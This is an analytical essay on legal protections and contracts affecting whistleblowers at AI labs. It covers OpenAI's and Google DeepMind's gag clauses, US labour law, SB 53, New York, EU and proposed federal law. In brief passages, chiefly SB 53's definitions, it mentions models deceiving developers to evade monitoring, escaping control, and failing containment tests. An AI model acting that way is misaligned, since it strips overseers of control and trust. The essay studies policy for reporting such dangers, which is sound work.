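In another letter in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on the military use of AI. They accused the US government of trying to divide AI companies by making each fear that the others would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their reply: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Employees who will report a danger only if others join them also don't know where their colleagues stand.

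A statement of opinion can attract far more signatures than a disclosure of facts. More than a thousand people can agree that the industry may need to slow down, but perhaps six know that a particular model failed its containment test. If those six publish the result, they may break their confidentiality agreements, and managers have only six people to suspect. Colleagues who do not know about the test can support the six but cannot corroborate the result.

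Open letters can still help the six by showing them which colleagues share their worries and might join a report. But managers can read the signatures too, and after a leak they may look first at the people who signed. Someone planning to disclose evidence may therefore be safer if she has never signed an open letter.

### When US labour law protects a group

In the United States, employees who act together have some legal protection even if they do not belong to a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". This usually covers two or more employees who raise a shared complaint about their pay or working conditions. It can also cover one employee who speaks for others or tries to persuade them to act. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that a company had broken the law by firing seven non-union workers who had walked out of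 a bitterly cold workshop. In 1978 it ruled that the Act can also protect employees who seek help outside their company, for instance by appealing to legislators.

The National Labor Relations Act protects a joint complaint only if it relates to the workers' interests as employees, which is a problem for staff who are worried about the public. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, refused to protect two nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because their concern was for the patients. A joint letter warning that a model could help terrorists might fail for the same reason. Evaluators would have a stronger case if they jointly objected to pressure to sign test summaries they believed were false, since that concerns how the lab treats them at work.

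Staff can also lose protection because of what they say. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television company fire technicians who had publicly attacked the quality of its programmes but had not mentioned their dispute over working conditions. Lab employees who called a model unsafe without mentioning their own treatment would run a similar risk, and a greater one if they revealed trade secrets.

The Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors. Supervisors include anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct other staff on the company's behalf. Many senior researchers who lead teams may therefore be excluded. The courts also exclude managers who help set company policy, and the Act generally does not protect people who work abroad, such as Google DeepMind's staff in London.

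A covered employee has six months to file a charge with the Board. If she wins, the Board can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages, but it cannot award punitive damages or pay her a reward.

The Act may be most useful in the early conversations that a joint report depends on. An engineer who asks her colleagues whether managers have punished them for raising concerns is discussing working conditions, so the law probably protects her if she is trying to organise a response. The law probably does not protect her if she asks them only whether the model is safe.

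## Non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms

Ten engineers who are ready to sign a joint report may each have promised, years earlier, not to talk about what they know. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) bars an employee from revealing confidential information, such as a model's design or the results of an internal test. A non-disparagement clause bars her from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. An evaluator who tells a journalist that a model failed a containment test may break both. If she says only that her former employer is careless, she breaks only the non-disparagement clause.

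Employees usually sign an NDA when they join, because they see secrets from the start. They may sign a non-disparagement clause at the same time, or the company may ask for one when they leave, often in exchange for severance pay. A new recruit has no scandal in mind and may hardly read the clause, but a departing employee knows what she would be giving up, so the company has to offer her something or threaten her with a loss.

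Courts rarely decide whether such a clause is valid. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 25 percent chance that her lab would sue her for reporting a problem, and that lawyers and damages would cost her $1 million. The clause then adds $250,000 to her expected cost of reporting, even if the lab does not intend to sue or a judge would dismiss the case.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company (key passage quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which were likely worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed.

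OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people had already earned unless they agreed to stay silent. Companies normally offer extra money for silence, which OpenAI avoided paying. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) quotes an employment lawyer who called the threat "egregious and unusual". Vox also found that two departing employees had only seven days to sign, which left them little time to get legal advice.

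The ban on mentioning the agreement made collective silence worse. Former staff who had signed could not explain why they were saying nothing. A current employee who saw several safety researchers leave without criticizing the lab might have concluded that they had no serious concerns.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024, although he expected to lose nearly $2 million in equity, most of his family's wealth. Unlike colleagues who had signed, he was free to say publicly that he had given up a large sum to keep his right to criticise the company.

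The day after Vox's first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Within days, OpenAI told former employees in writing that they would keep their shares, and released them from their non-disparagement promises unless those promises were mutual. It also said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers.

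Vox's later reporting raised questions about how much the company's leaders had known. Vox, as quoted by Hasnain, describes a letter telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter, but he told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Business Insider also mentions a document from April 2023 with Altman's signature, though a busy executive can sign a document without reading it closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of having lied to staff about what he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and made the accusation in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

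OpenAI's retreat left confidentiality obligations in place. Kokotajlo helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter in June, but Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the signatories' agreements with their employers limited what they could say.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the contracts required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any right to a whistleblower award. In the earlier calculation for one employee's decision, waiving the award would reduce her expected reward, *q* × *A*, to zero without reducing her losses. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint.

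### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

A similar clause at Google DeepMind became public in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, she added that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it made no exception for disclosures that British law protects. He also said he had raised the problem in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

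Liguori's interview prompted current staff in the UK to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. Some criticised it openly, while others posted an emoji that read "1984", after George Orwell's novel. Even a protest as small as an emoji lets people see that their colleagues object too.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A spokesperson said on 3 November that Google had recently removed the restriction on former employees from its terms for new hires. The change does not alter existing contracts or affect what new hires may say while they work there. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* quotes Google's statement to the BBC that it has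 strict policies against retaliation.

Staff asked Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* explains that deleting it would give them a clear legal guarantee. OpenAI had released most of its former employees from their promises, but Google said only that it would not enforce the clause. A later executive might try to reverse that decision, so someone who plans to criticise the company in five years cannot be sure the clause will still go unenforced.

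### What British law already cancels

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes part of the DeepMind clause void. Under that section, a term in any agreement between a worker and her employer is void to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. This includes agreements she signs when she leaves.

To make a protected disclosure, a worker must reveal information that she reasonably believes tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or one of a few other listed failures. She must also reasonably believe that revealing it is in the public interest. A danger can qualify even if it breaks no law, so a DeepMind evaluator could be covered if she told the right authority that a lawful model release would put lives at risk. The conditions for going to the press are much stricter.

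The rest of the clause may remain enforceable. If a former researcher writes only that Google's military work is shameful, section 43J probably would not help her, because that is an opinion rather than information about a listed failure. A forecast that the next model will escape human control is harder to classify. She might have to pay a lawyer to tell her whether she could publish it, and the lawyer might not be sure.

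### Why a void clause still keeps people quiet

An employee who talked to the Washington Post doubted that Google could enforce its clause, but feared that it would silence colleagues anyway. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), supports this fear. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials at four agencies and specialists at six organisations that work on whistleblowing. Most of the specialists said that a broad or unclear NDA can deter people even when no court would enforce it, because employees may not know it is unenforceable. Two also said that the cost of legal advice may deter people.

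NDAs had hindered investigations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Some people refused to talk to FTC officials, or limited what they said, because of an NDA. Others first told the company under investigation, as some NDAs require, which gave it time to prepare its answers. The FTC's competition staff had published a memo in June 2023 explaining that companies cannot enforce terms that obstruct FTC investigations, but few employees are likely to read such a memo before deciding whether to answer the agency's questions.

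GAO did not try to count how many people NDAs silence, and several of the organisations it consulted campaign for whistleblowers. Interviews also cannot separate fear of a lawsuit from fear of dismissal. Still, the FTC's account is useful because it describes people who cited the contract as their reason for holding back information that a government investigator had asked for.

Knowing the law may not be enough for someone who will speak only if others do. In the earlier example, an engineer on a team of ten would join a report if she thought each colleague was at least 20 percent likely to speak. Suppose she knows the clause is void but thinks only half of her colleagues know this. If she thinks those who know are each 30 percent likely to speak and the others certainly will not, her estimate for each colleague is 15 percent, so the clause keeps her silent even though she knows it is void.

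For this reason, all ten could learn separately that the clause is void and still stay silent. Each also needs to know that the others have learned it.

### What labs can reasonably keep secret

Labs have good reasons to use NDAs. A competitor could save a lot of time and money by learning how a lab trained its latest model, and a criminal or foreign government could misuse the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Evidence of a safety problem may also be dangerous. If a model can break into a power company's network, an evaluator's report might include a working method for doing so, and the lab should be able to stop the evaluator from posting it online.

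The lab has a much weaker reason to stop her from giving the same report to a government official who can keep it secret. US law already makes this distinction. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an employee is not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But this protection doesn't help someone whose lab has done something dangerous that appears to be legal.

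Non-disparagement clauses are harder to justify on security grounds, because an NDA already covers secrets and defamation law covers harmful false statements of fact. The clause mainly adds a restriction on opinions and true statements about public facts. A company may still want one to avoid a long public quarrel with a former employee, and some employees want the same promise in return.

Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that an employee who criticises her employer is not necessarily impartial. She may misjudge a risk, lack the full business context or disagree with a lawful decision. But a lab can answer a mistaken critic in public, and usually has more information and a larger audience than she does. It would be reasonable to let labs keep narrow NDAs that list what is secret and allow confidential reports to named authorities,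 but not lifetime bans on criticism.

### Cancelling a clause after someone speaks

Section 43J helps a worker defend herself after she has spoken, or when the company threatens to sue. Bullock and Arnold support a similar provision in the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would prevent contracts from waiving the rights the bill creates. They accept that courts might already refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but argue that even a lawsuit likely to fail can discourage people from reporting.

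Cancelling the clause can be enough when colleagues are each waiting for somebody else to report. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, ten colleagues each valued a report at 10 and lost 4 by making it, and the chance that nobody reported was 36 percent. At $250,000 a unit, the fear of a lawsuit raises the cost from 4 to 5, and the chance of silence rises to:

(5/10)^(10/9) ≈ 46%

Suppose one of the ten learns from a lawyer that the clause is void, and the others do not know she has asked. Her cost falls back to 4. If her colleagues behave as before, there is a 50 percent chance that all nine stay silent, so a report is worth 5 to her (half of 10). She therefore reports, even though she is the only one who has learned that the clause is void.

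A private conversation with a lawyer doesn't help people who are afraid to stand alone, because an engineer can't learn from it what her colleagues will do. It also does little to overcome loyalty. Three managers who have agreed to hide a failed test would keep the secret even without a contract.

Voiding a clause can make it easier for staff to speak after a company has paid for their silence. If OpenAI could not enforce a promise of silence or withhold the shares, a departing researcher could sign, keep her equity and still report. But she would have to trust that OpenAI could do neither, with perhaps $2 million at stake, and Kokotajlo did not know in advance that OpenAI would back down.

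### Banning the clause outright

A ban on a clause punishes the company for using it, even if no one has tried to speak. The main American example is SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC directly about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement.

By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 enforcement actions over attempts to impede reporting, including 11 in fiscal 2024, the most in any year. GAO puts the largest penalty at $18 million but does not name the companies. Public SEC announcements show what kinds of terms have led to penalties:

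| Company | Year | What the company did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, an engineering contractor | 2015 | Warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss them without the legal department's approval | $130,000 |
| Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company | 2023 | Made departing staff give up whistleblower awards | $225,000 |
| D. E. Shaw, an investment firm | 2023 | Barred staff from giving confidential information to outsiders, and made some leavers state that they had filed no complaints before it released deferred pay | $10 million |
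| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | Let clients who had received settlements answer the SEC's questions but not approach it themselves | $18 million |

The KBR case shows how a ban differs from section 43J. The SEC penalized KBR for the wording alone, without knowing of anyone the company had stopped from reporting. The Monolith case shows that the rule can apply to companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Monolith is also the closest parallel to the whistleblowers' allegation that OpenAI made staff give up awards. D. E. Shaw's use of deferred pay resembles OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity.

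A ban is the strongest of these remedies when an employee has been paid to keep quiet. She has little reason to challenge the agreement, but the SEC can act without her. A ban also removes a cheap way to silence departing employees, who have no future bonuses to lose.

Someone who reports a breach of the rule could also earn a reward. If a lab had to pay $10 million for an unlawful exit agreement, the person who reported it might receive between $1 million and $3 million. A penalty as small as Monolith's would not qualify for an award. The whistleblower would not need to understand the lab's models, because her evidence would be her own contract. Her colleagues would have the same evidence, though, and the SEC would have little reason to pay those who sent it later.

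Staff must know about a ban on terms that restrict reporting before it can make reporting easier for them. This is true whether they are waiting for someone else to report or are afraid to report alone, but those who are afraid also need to know that their colleagues know about the ban. Old contracts make this harder, because a lab might quietly delete a clause from its templates, as Google did for new hires, while thousands of people still have contracts that contain it. As part of its settlement, KBR agreed to contact employees who had signed its statement and tell them that they did not need permission to go to the government.

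The rule also covers only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. A lab could comply by adding an exception for the SEC and still threaten an engineer who warned another agency that a model was dangerous. A rule designed for AI would have to cover staff who report a serious danger to any agency able to assess it. California's SB 53 already restricts contracts that would prevent some of these reports.

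### Telling everyone what they may say

Lawmakers can also require companies to explain employees' rights in plain words. Under California's Silenced No More Act, which took effect in 2022, a non-disparagement clause in an exit agreement must come with a statement that the employee may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. According to GAO, these include harassment, discrimination, and any other conduct the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. An engineer worried about a dangerous but legal model would learn little from this statement, so the statement required by an AI law would also need to cover dangers and name the agencies that can receive a report.

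A notice to all staff helps most when people will speak only if others do. In the example above, the engineer thought that half of her colleagues did not know the clause was void. If a manager reads the notice aloud to the whole team, the engineer knows that everyone has heard it. Her estimate of the chance that each colleague will speak rises from 15 to 30 percent, above the 20 percent she needs. Ten private emails with the same words might not have this effect, because she could not tell whether anyone else had received or read one.

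The same notice helps less when colleagues are each waiting for someone else to report. It reduces what each of the ten stands to lose by reporting, so the chance that nobody reports falls from 46 to 36 percent. The drop is no larger because each person also expects the others to be more likely to report, and so has more reason to leave it to them.

A notice would not persuade someone who stays silent out of loyalty, and might irritate her if it sounded like an invitation to inform on friends. It could still take away the excuse of an employee who tells herself that her contract forbids reporting, and she would then have to admit that she is choosing not to report.

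Notices are easy to include, but companies may leave them out or put them deep in a contract. The Defend Trade Secrets Act requires employers to mention its whistleblower protection in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that fails to do so cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues an employee who was not given the notice over trade secrets, but it pays no fine. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that even the agency's own NDAs with federal employees did not meet a legal requirement to include such a notice.

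AI labs could start changing these terms without waiting for a new law. Google could delete the lifetime clause from existing contracts, write to everyone who has left, and tell current staff at a meeting which authorities they may contact and that they need no permission to do so. The message should also explain what they may not reveal, such as model weights or the details of an unfixed security flaw. An engineer who knows the limits is less likely to reveal a real secret by accident or to assume that everything she knows is secret.

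## What the law protects, and where employees can report

A lab can tell its staff which authorities they may contact, but the law determines whether the lab can dismiss someone for contacting them. Suppose a researcher who works on making models run faster hears from a friend on the safety team that their lab released its newest model without testing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Her legal protection depends on where she works, what her job is, whom she tells, and whether the lab had publicly promised to run the test.

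The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, explains that separate federal statutes protect workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing. None was written for AI. If the lab had misled investors about the test, the Dodd-Frank Act would protect the researcher when she told the SEC. Otherwise she would have to rely mainly on state law.

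### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in any job, but not independent contractors. An employee can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to her manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not protect disclosures to journalists. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a law or regulation, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

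If the lab dismisses her, she can sue for lost pay and legal fees. She has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also make the lab pay her a penalty of up to $10,000, which is about four days' pay for someone who earns $1 million a year.

In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that a report is protected even if the person who receives it already knows about the violation. This helps staff at AI labs, who often complain about decisions their managers made. It also means the tenth engineer to report a violation has the same protection as the first.

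The requirement of a violation became easier to meet in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Under the law, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework for their most powerful models and follow it. If the lab promised the biological-weapons test in its framework, skipping the test broke state law, and section 1102.5 protects the researcher who reports it. If the lab promised only to test "where appropriate", she may have no violation to report. A lab can therefore reduce the number of protected reports by making vaguer promises.

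She might still have a claim under common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Courts in many states do not let employers fire people for reasons that contradict a clearly established public policy. But LawAI notes that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether this protection will help a particular whistleblower, so someone deciding whether to report can take little comfort from it.

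### SB 53 and its "covered employees"

SB 53's own whistleblower provisions cover some dangers even when no law has been broken. They protect only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a developer losing control of a model, resulting in injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

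An evaluator who runs biological-weapons tests clearly qualifies, but a researcher who makes models faster does not. The law is less clear about a security engineer who guards a model's weights or a product manager who helps decide when to release it. Either might have to pay for legal advice before reporting anything.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53. She can also report that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

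- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

Many serious dangers fail this test. LawAI, writing about an earlier draft, gives the example of a model that provides very effective instructions for terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. The enacted list does not include conventional explosives either. A model that helped human hackers shut down a power grid would probably fall outside the list too, if the hackers stayed in charge.

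The list of people who can receive a report is also short. It includes the California Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's manager and any covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem. It leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An evaluator who reported to that office could still rely on section 1102.5 if they reported a violation, but not if they reported a danger that broke no law.

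Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue, ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and recover legal fees. The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. To use this channel, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation. The company must update her on its investigation every month. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with those accused in a report. The researcher has no right to use this channel, though a lab could choose to open it to everyone.

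SB 53 as introduced would have protected contractors as well as employees, according to LawAI. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

Supporters of a narrow law can point out that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious AI safety bill in 2024. LawAI thinks SB 53's drafters were trying to minimise controversy, and some prominent opponents of the vetoed bill approved of the new one.

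Section 1102.5 protects employees who report lawbreaking, including those SB 53 leaves out, so "illusion" is too strong a word for their protection. The word more fairly describes what SB 53 offers to contractors, and to most employees who want to report a danger that breaks no law.

### New York and Illinois

An opinion article in Bloomberg Government calls California's AI law imperfect but the best protection in any state. For the researcher, though, New York and Illinois offer better protection because their general whistleblower laws cover employees in any job and do not require a violation.

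Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects someone who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers former employees and many independent contractors. She can report to a supervisor or a public body, but she usually has to make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor first. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes her supervisor already knows and will not act. A successful whistleblower can get her job back, or pay in place of it, along with lost wages, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. A court can also award punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

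LawAI shows that Illinois, like New York, protects more than reports of lawbreaking, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states. The Illinois law covers employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay.

New York and Illinois have also passed AI safety laws that take effect in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 resembles California's law but adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These duties help whistleblowers indirectly. An engineer who knows that her lab took a week to report a critical safety incident will be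 able to point to a clear violation of New York's law without having to prove that the incident was dangerous.

The RAISE Act as first proposed had its own employee protections, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. They appear to have been removed before Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025, although IAPP's *A view from DC* counts whistleblower protections among the features of all three states' AI laws. New York staff lose little either way because section 740 already covers them, but many frontier lab employees work in California.

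### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026, those laws have included the AI Act.

The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. It also protects anyone who helps a whistleblower report, and colleagues who might face retaliation for their connection to the whistleblower. If the researcher in the example worked in Dublin, her friend on the safety team could have protection too.

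She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess serious risks, so skipping a biological-weapons test could well be a breach. The Directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach. That might help her if the lab had used a loophole to avoid the test, but it does not cover every danger that the AI Act fails to regulate.

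The Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, but employees can go straight to the authorities. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. None of the American laws described here offers this protection. If employees suffer harm at work after reporting, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. Employees can seek full compensation, and no contract can waive their rights.

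The Directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, so Google DeepMind's London staff depend on the Employment Rights Act. It also does not stop a Californian employer from dismissing someone in San Francisco who reports to EU authorities. Section 1102.5 might not help that employee, because it protects reports about violations of American law.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role and wherever in the United States they worked. It would let them report security weaknesses that could allow someone to steal state-of-the-art AI technology. It would also let them report an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger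 to public safety, public health or national security.

An AI violation requires a "failure," so a dangerous model is not a violation if the lab is handling the danger well. The researcher would need to reasonably believe both that the untested model posed a specific danger and that the lab had not dealt with it properly.

An employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, her supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to act. If the lab punished her for reporting, she would be entitled to her old job with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. The lab could not use a contract to take these rights away or force her into private arbitration first.

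Doubling the lost pay can offset the risk of losing the case. Suppose a lab fires an employee from a job that pays $1 million a year, and she earns $300,000 a year elsewhere during the two years her case takes. She has lost $1.4 million and could recover $2.8 million. If she has an even chance of winning, her expected award is $1.4 million, which equals her lost pay. Ordinary back pay would cover only half of that on average. She might still have to argue over whether her lost equity counts as pay.

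The bill's short deadline for complaints is easy to miss. An employee can sue only after she has complained to the Department of Labor and waited 180 days without a final decision. The bill borrows its rules for these complaints from an aviation-safety law, which allows 90 days to file, so someone who spent four months recovering from her dismissal and looking for a lawyer might lose her claim. The six-year limit that Legal 500 describes applies to the lawsuit.

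The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, and the exception in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover someone who reveals trade secrets to report a danger that breaks no law. A lab could argue that an engineer who handed over confidential test results about such a danger had acted unlawfully and lost the bill's protection. Courts might reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the trade-secret exception to reports of danger.

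Senator Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, and the Senate sent it to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

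In late September, Grassley sought unanimous consent, which avoids a long debate but fails if any senator objects. The bill was still pending in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the House version had not reached a markup, where a committee edits a bill and votes on it. It is unclear whether the amendment will remain in the final defence bill.

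Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes there, so Republican support will still matter. President Trump could also veto a bill, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that he has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back. Whistleblower protection may have a better chance than most AI legislation because it has had sponsors in both parties and does not restrict what labs can build.

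### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) lists no whistleblower provision, though the June draft that the bill grew out of had one. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split that draft into 11 bills for different committees, so the safety rules and the staff protections could now pass or fail separately.

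The FRONTIER Act would also override some state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of this kind of law. The bill preserves laws that apply to everyone, so section 1102.5 and the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois should remain in force.

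It is less clear whether the federal law would cancel SB 53's own whistleblower provisions. They do not directly regulate transparency, audits or incident reports, but one thing they protect is reporting violations of SB 53's rules on those subjects. If the federal law cancelled those rules, that protection would have no effect.

In California, the change might make little difference to the researcher, because skipping a promised test would violate a federal law instead of a state one, and section 1102.5 covers both. But in a state with a weak whistleblower law, an employee who reported her lab for breaking the new federal rules could have no protection. Passing the FRONTIER Act together with S. 1792 would close that gap.

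Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one. By late November she had published a summary of this version but no bill text.

### Government channels for AI staff

An employee also needs to know where to send her report. S. 1792 would protect her if she went to "the appropriate regulatory official", but it does not identify that official, and no federal agency is responsible for receiving reports about dangerous AI models. LawAI recommends creating a hotline or a designated office, which would be easier to find and could handle trade secrets securely. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports from companies, and the same office could take reports from their staff.

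New York has gone further than the federal government. On 17 September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James urged workers who knew of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to contact her office (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can use a secure, confidential online portal. Mondaq lists the laws her office might enforce in response, including the RAISE Act, a state law on data security and the federal law against computer hacking. An employee who knew about an incident like the one at Hugging Face could therefore report it to her office.

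In November James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the state's AI laws. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says the unit appears to be the country's first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. The unit was still hiring lawyers in late November.

The portal does not protect anyone from retaliation. Section 740 covers people who work in New York. A Californian who reports a violation through the portal can probably rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to government agencies generally. But a Californian evaluator who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law would be safer reporting to California's attorney general, because SB 53 does not list New York's as a protected recipient.

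California's Attorney General runs a general whistleblower hotline that covered employees can use for SB 53 reports. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports it has reviewed. The summaries should provide the first official evidence of how often AI staff use such a law.

The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. An encrypted inbox lets the office ask them questions without learning who they are. This helps with complicated safety concerns, where a first message rarely contains everything an investigator needs.

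### Where the researcher has protection

Suppose the researcher reports to a government agency that her local law recognises. The table shows whether each law would protect her in two situations. In the first, the lab had promised to run the biological-weapons test in its published framework. In the second, it had made no such promise, but she has evidence that the model is dangerous.

| Law | The lab broke its promise | The lab broke no rule, but the model is dangerous |
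|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | No |
| California, SB 53's whistleblower provisions | No | No |
| New York, section 740 | Probably, from January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois, general whistleblower law | Probably, from January 2027 | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if skipping the test breached the AI Act | Only if the lab defeated the AI Act's purpose |
| S. 1792, if it became law | Only with evidence of danger | Yes, if the lab failed to respond properly |

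The second situation may be hard to prove. A skipped test shows that nobody knows how dangerous the model is, not that it poses a specific danger. The researcher would have a better case if an earlier version had given useful advice on growing a pathogen, or if her friend had seen the new model do so informally. A lab that avoids testing therefore avoids creating the evidence its staff would need. Legislators could solve this by protecting reports that a lab had skipped a test its competitors normally run, whether or not the lab had promised to run it.

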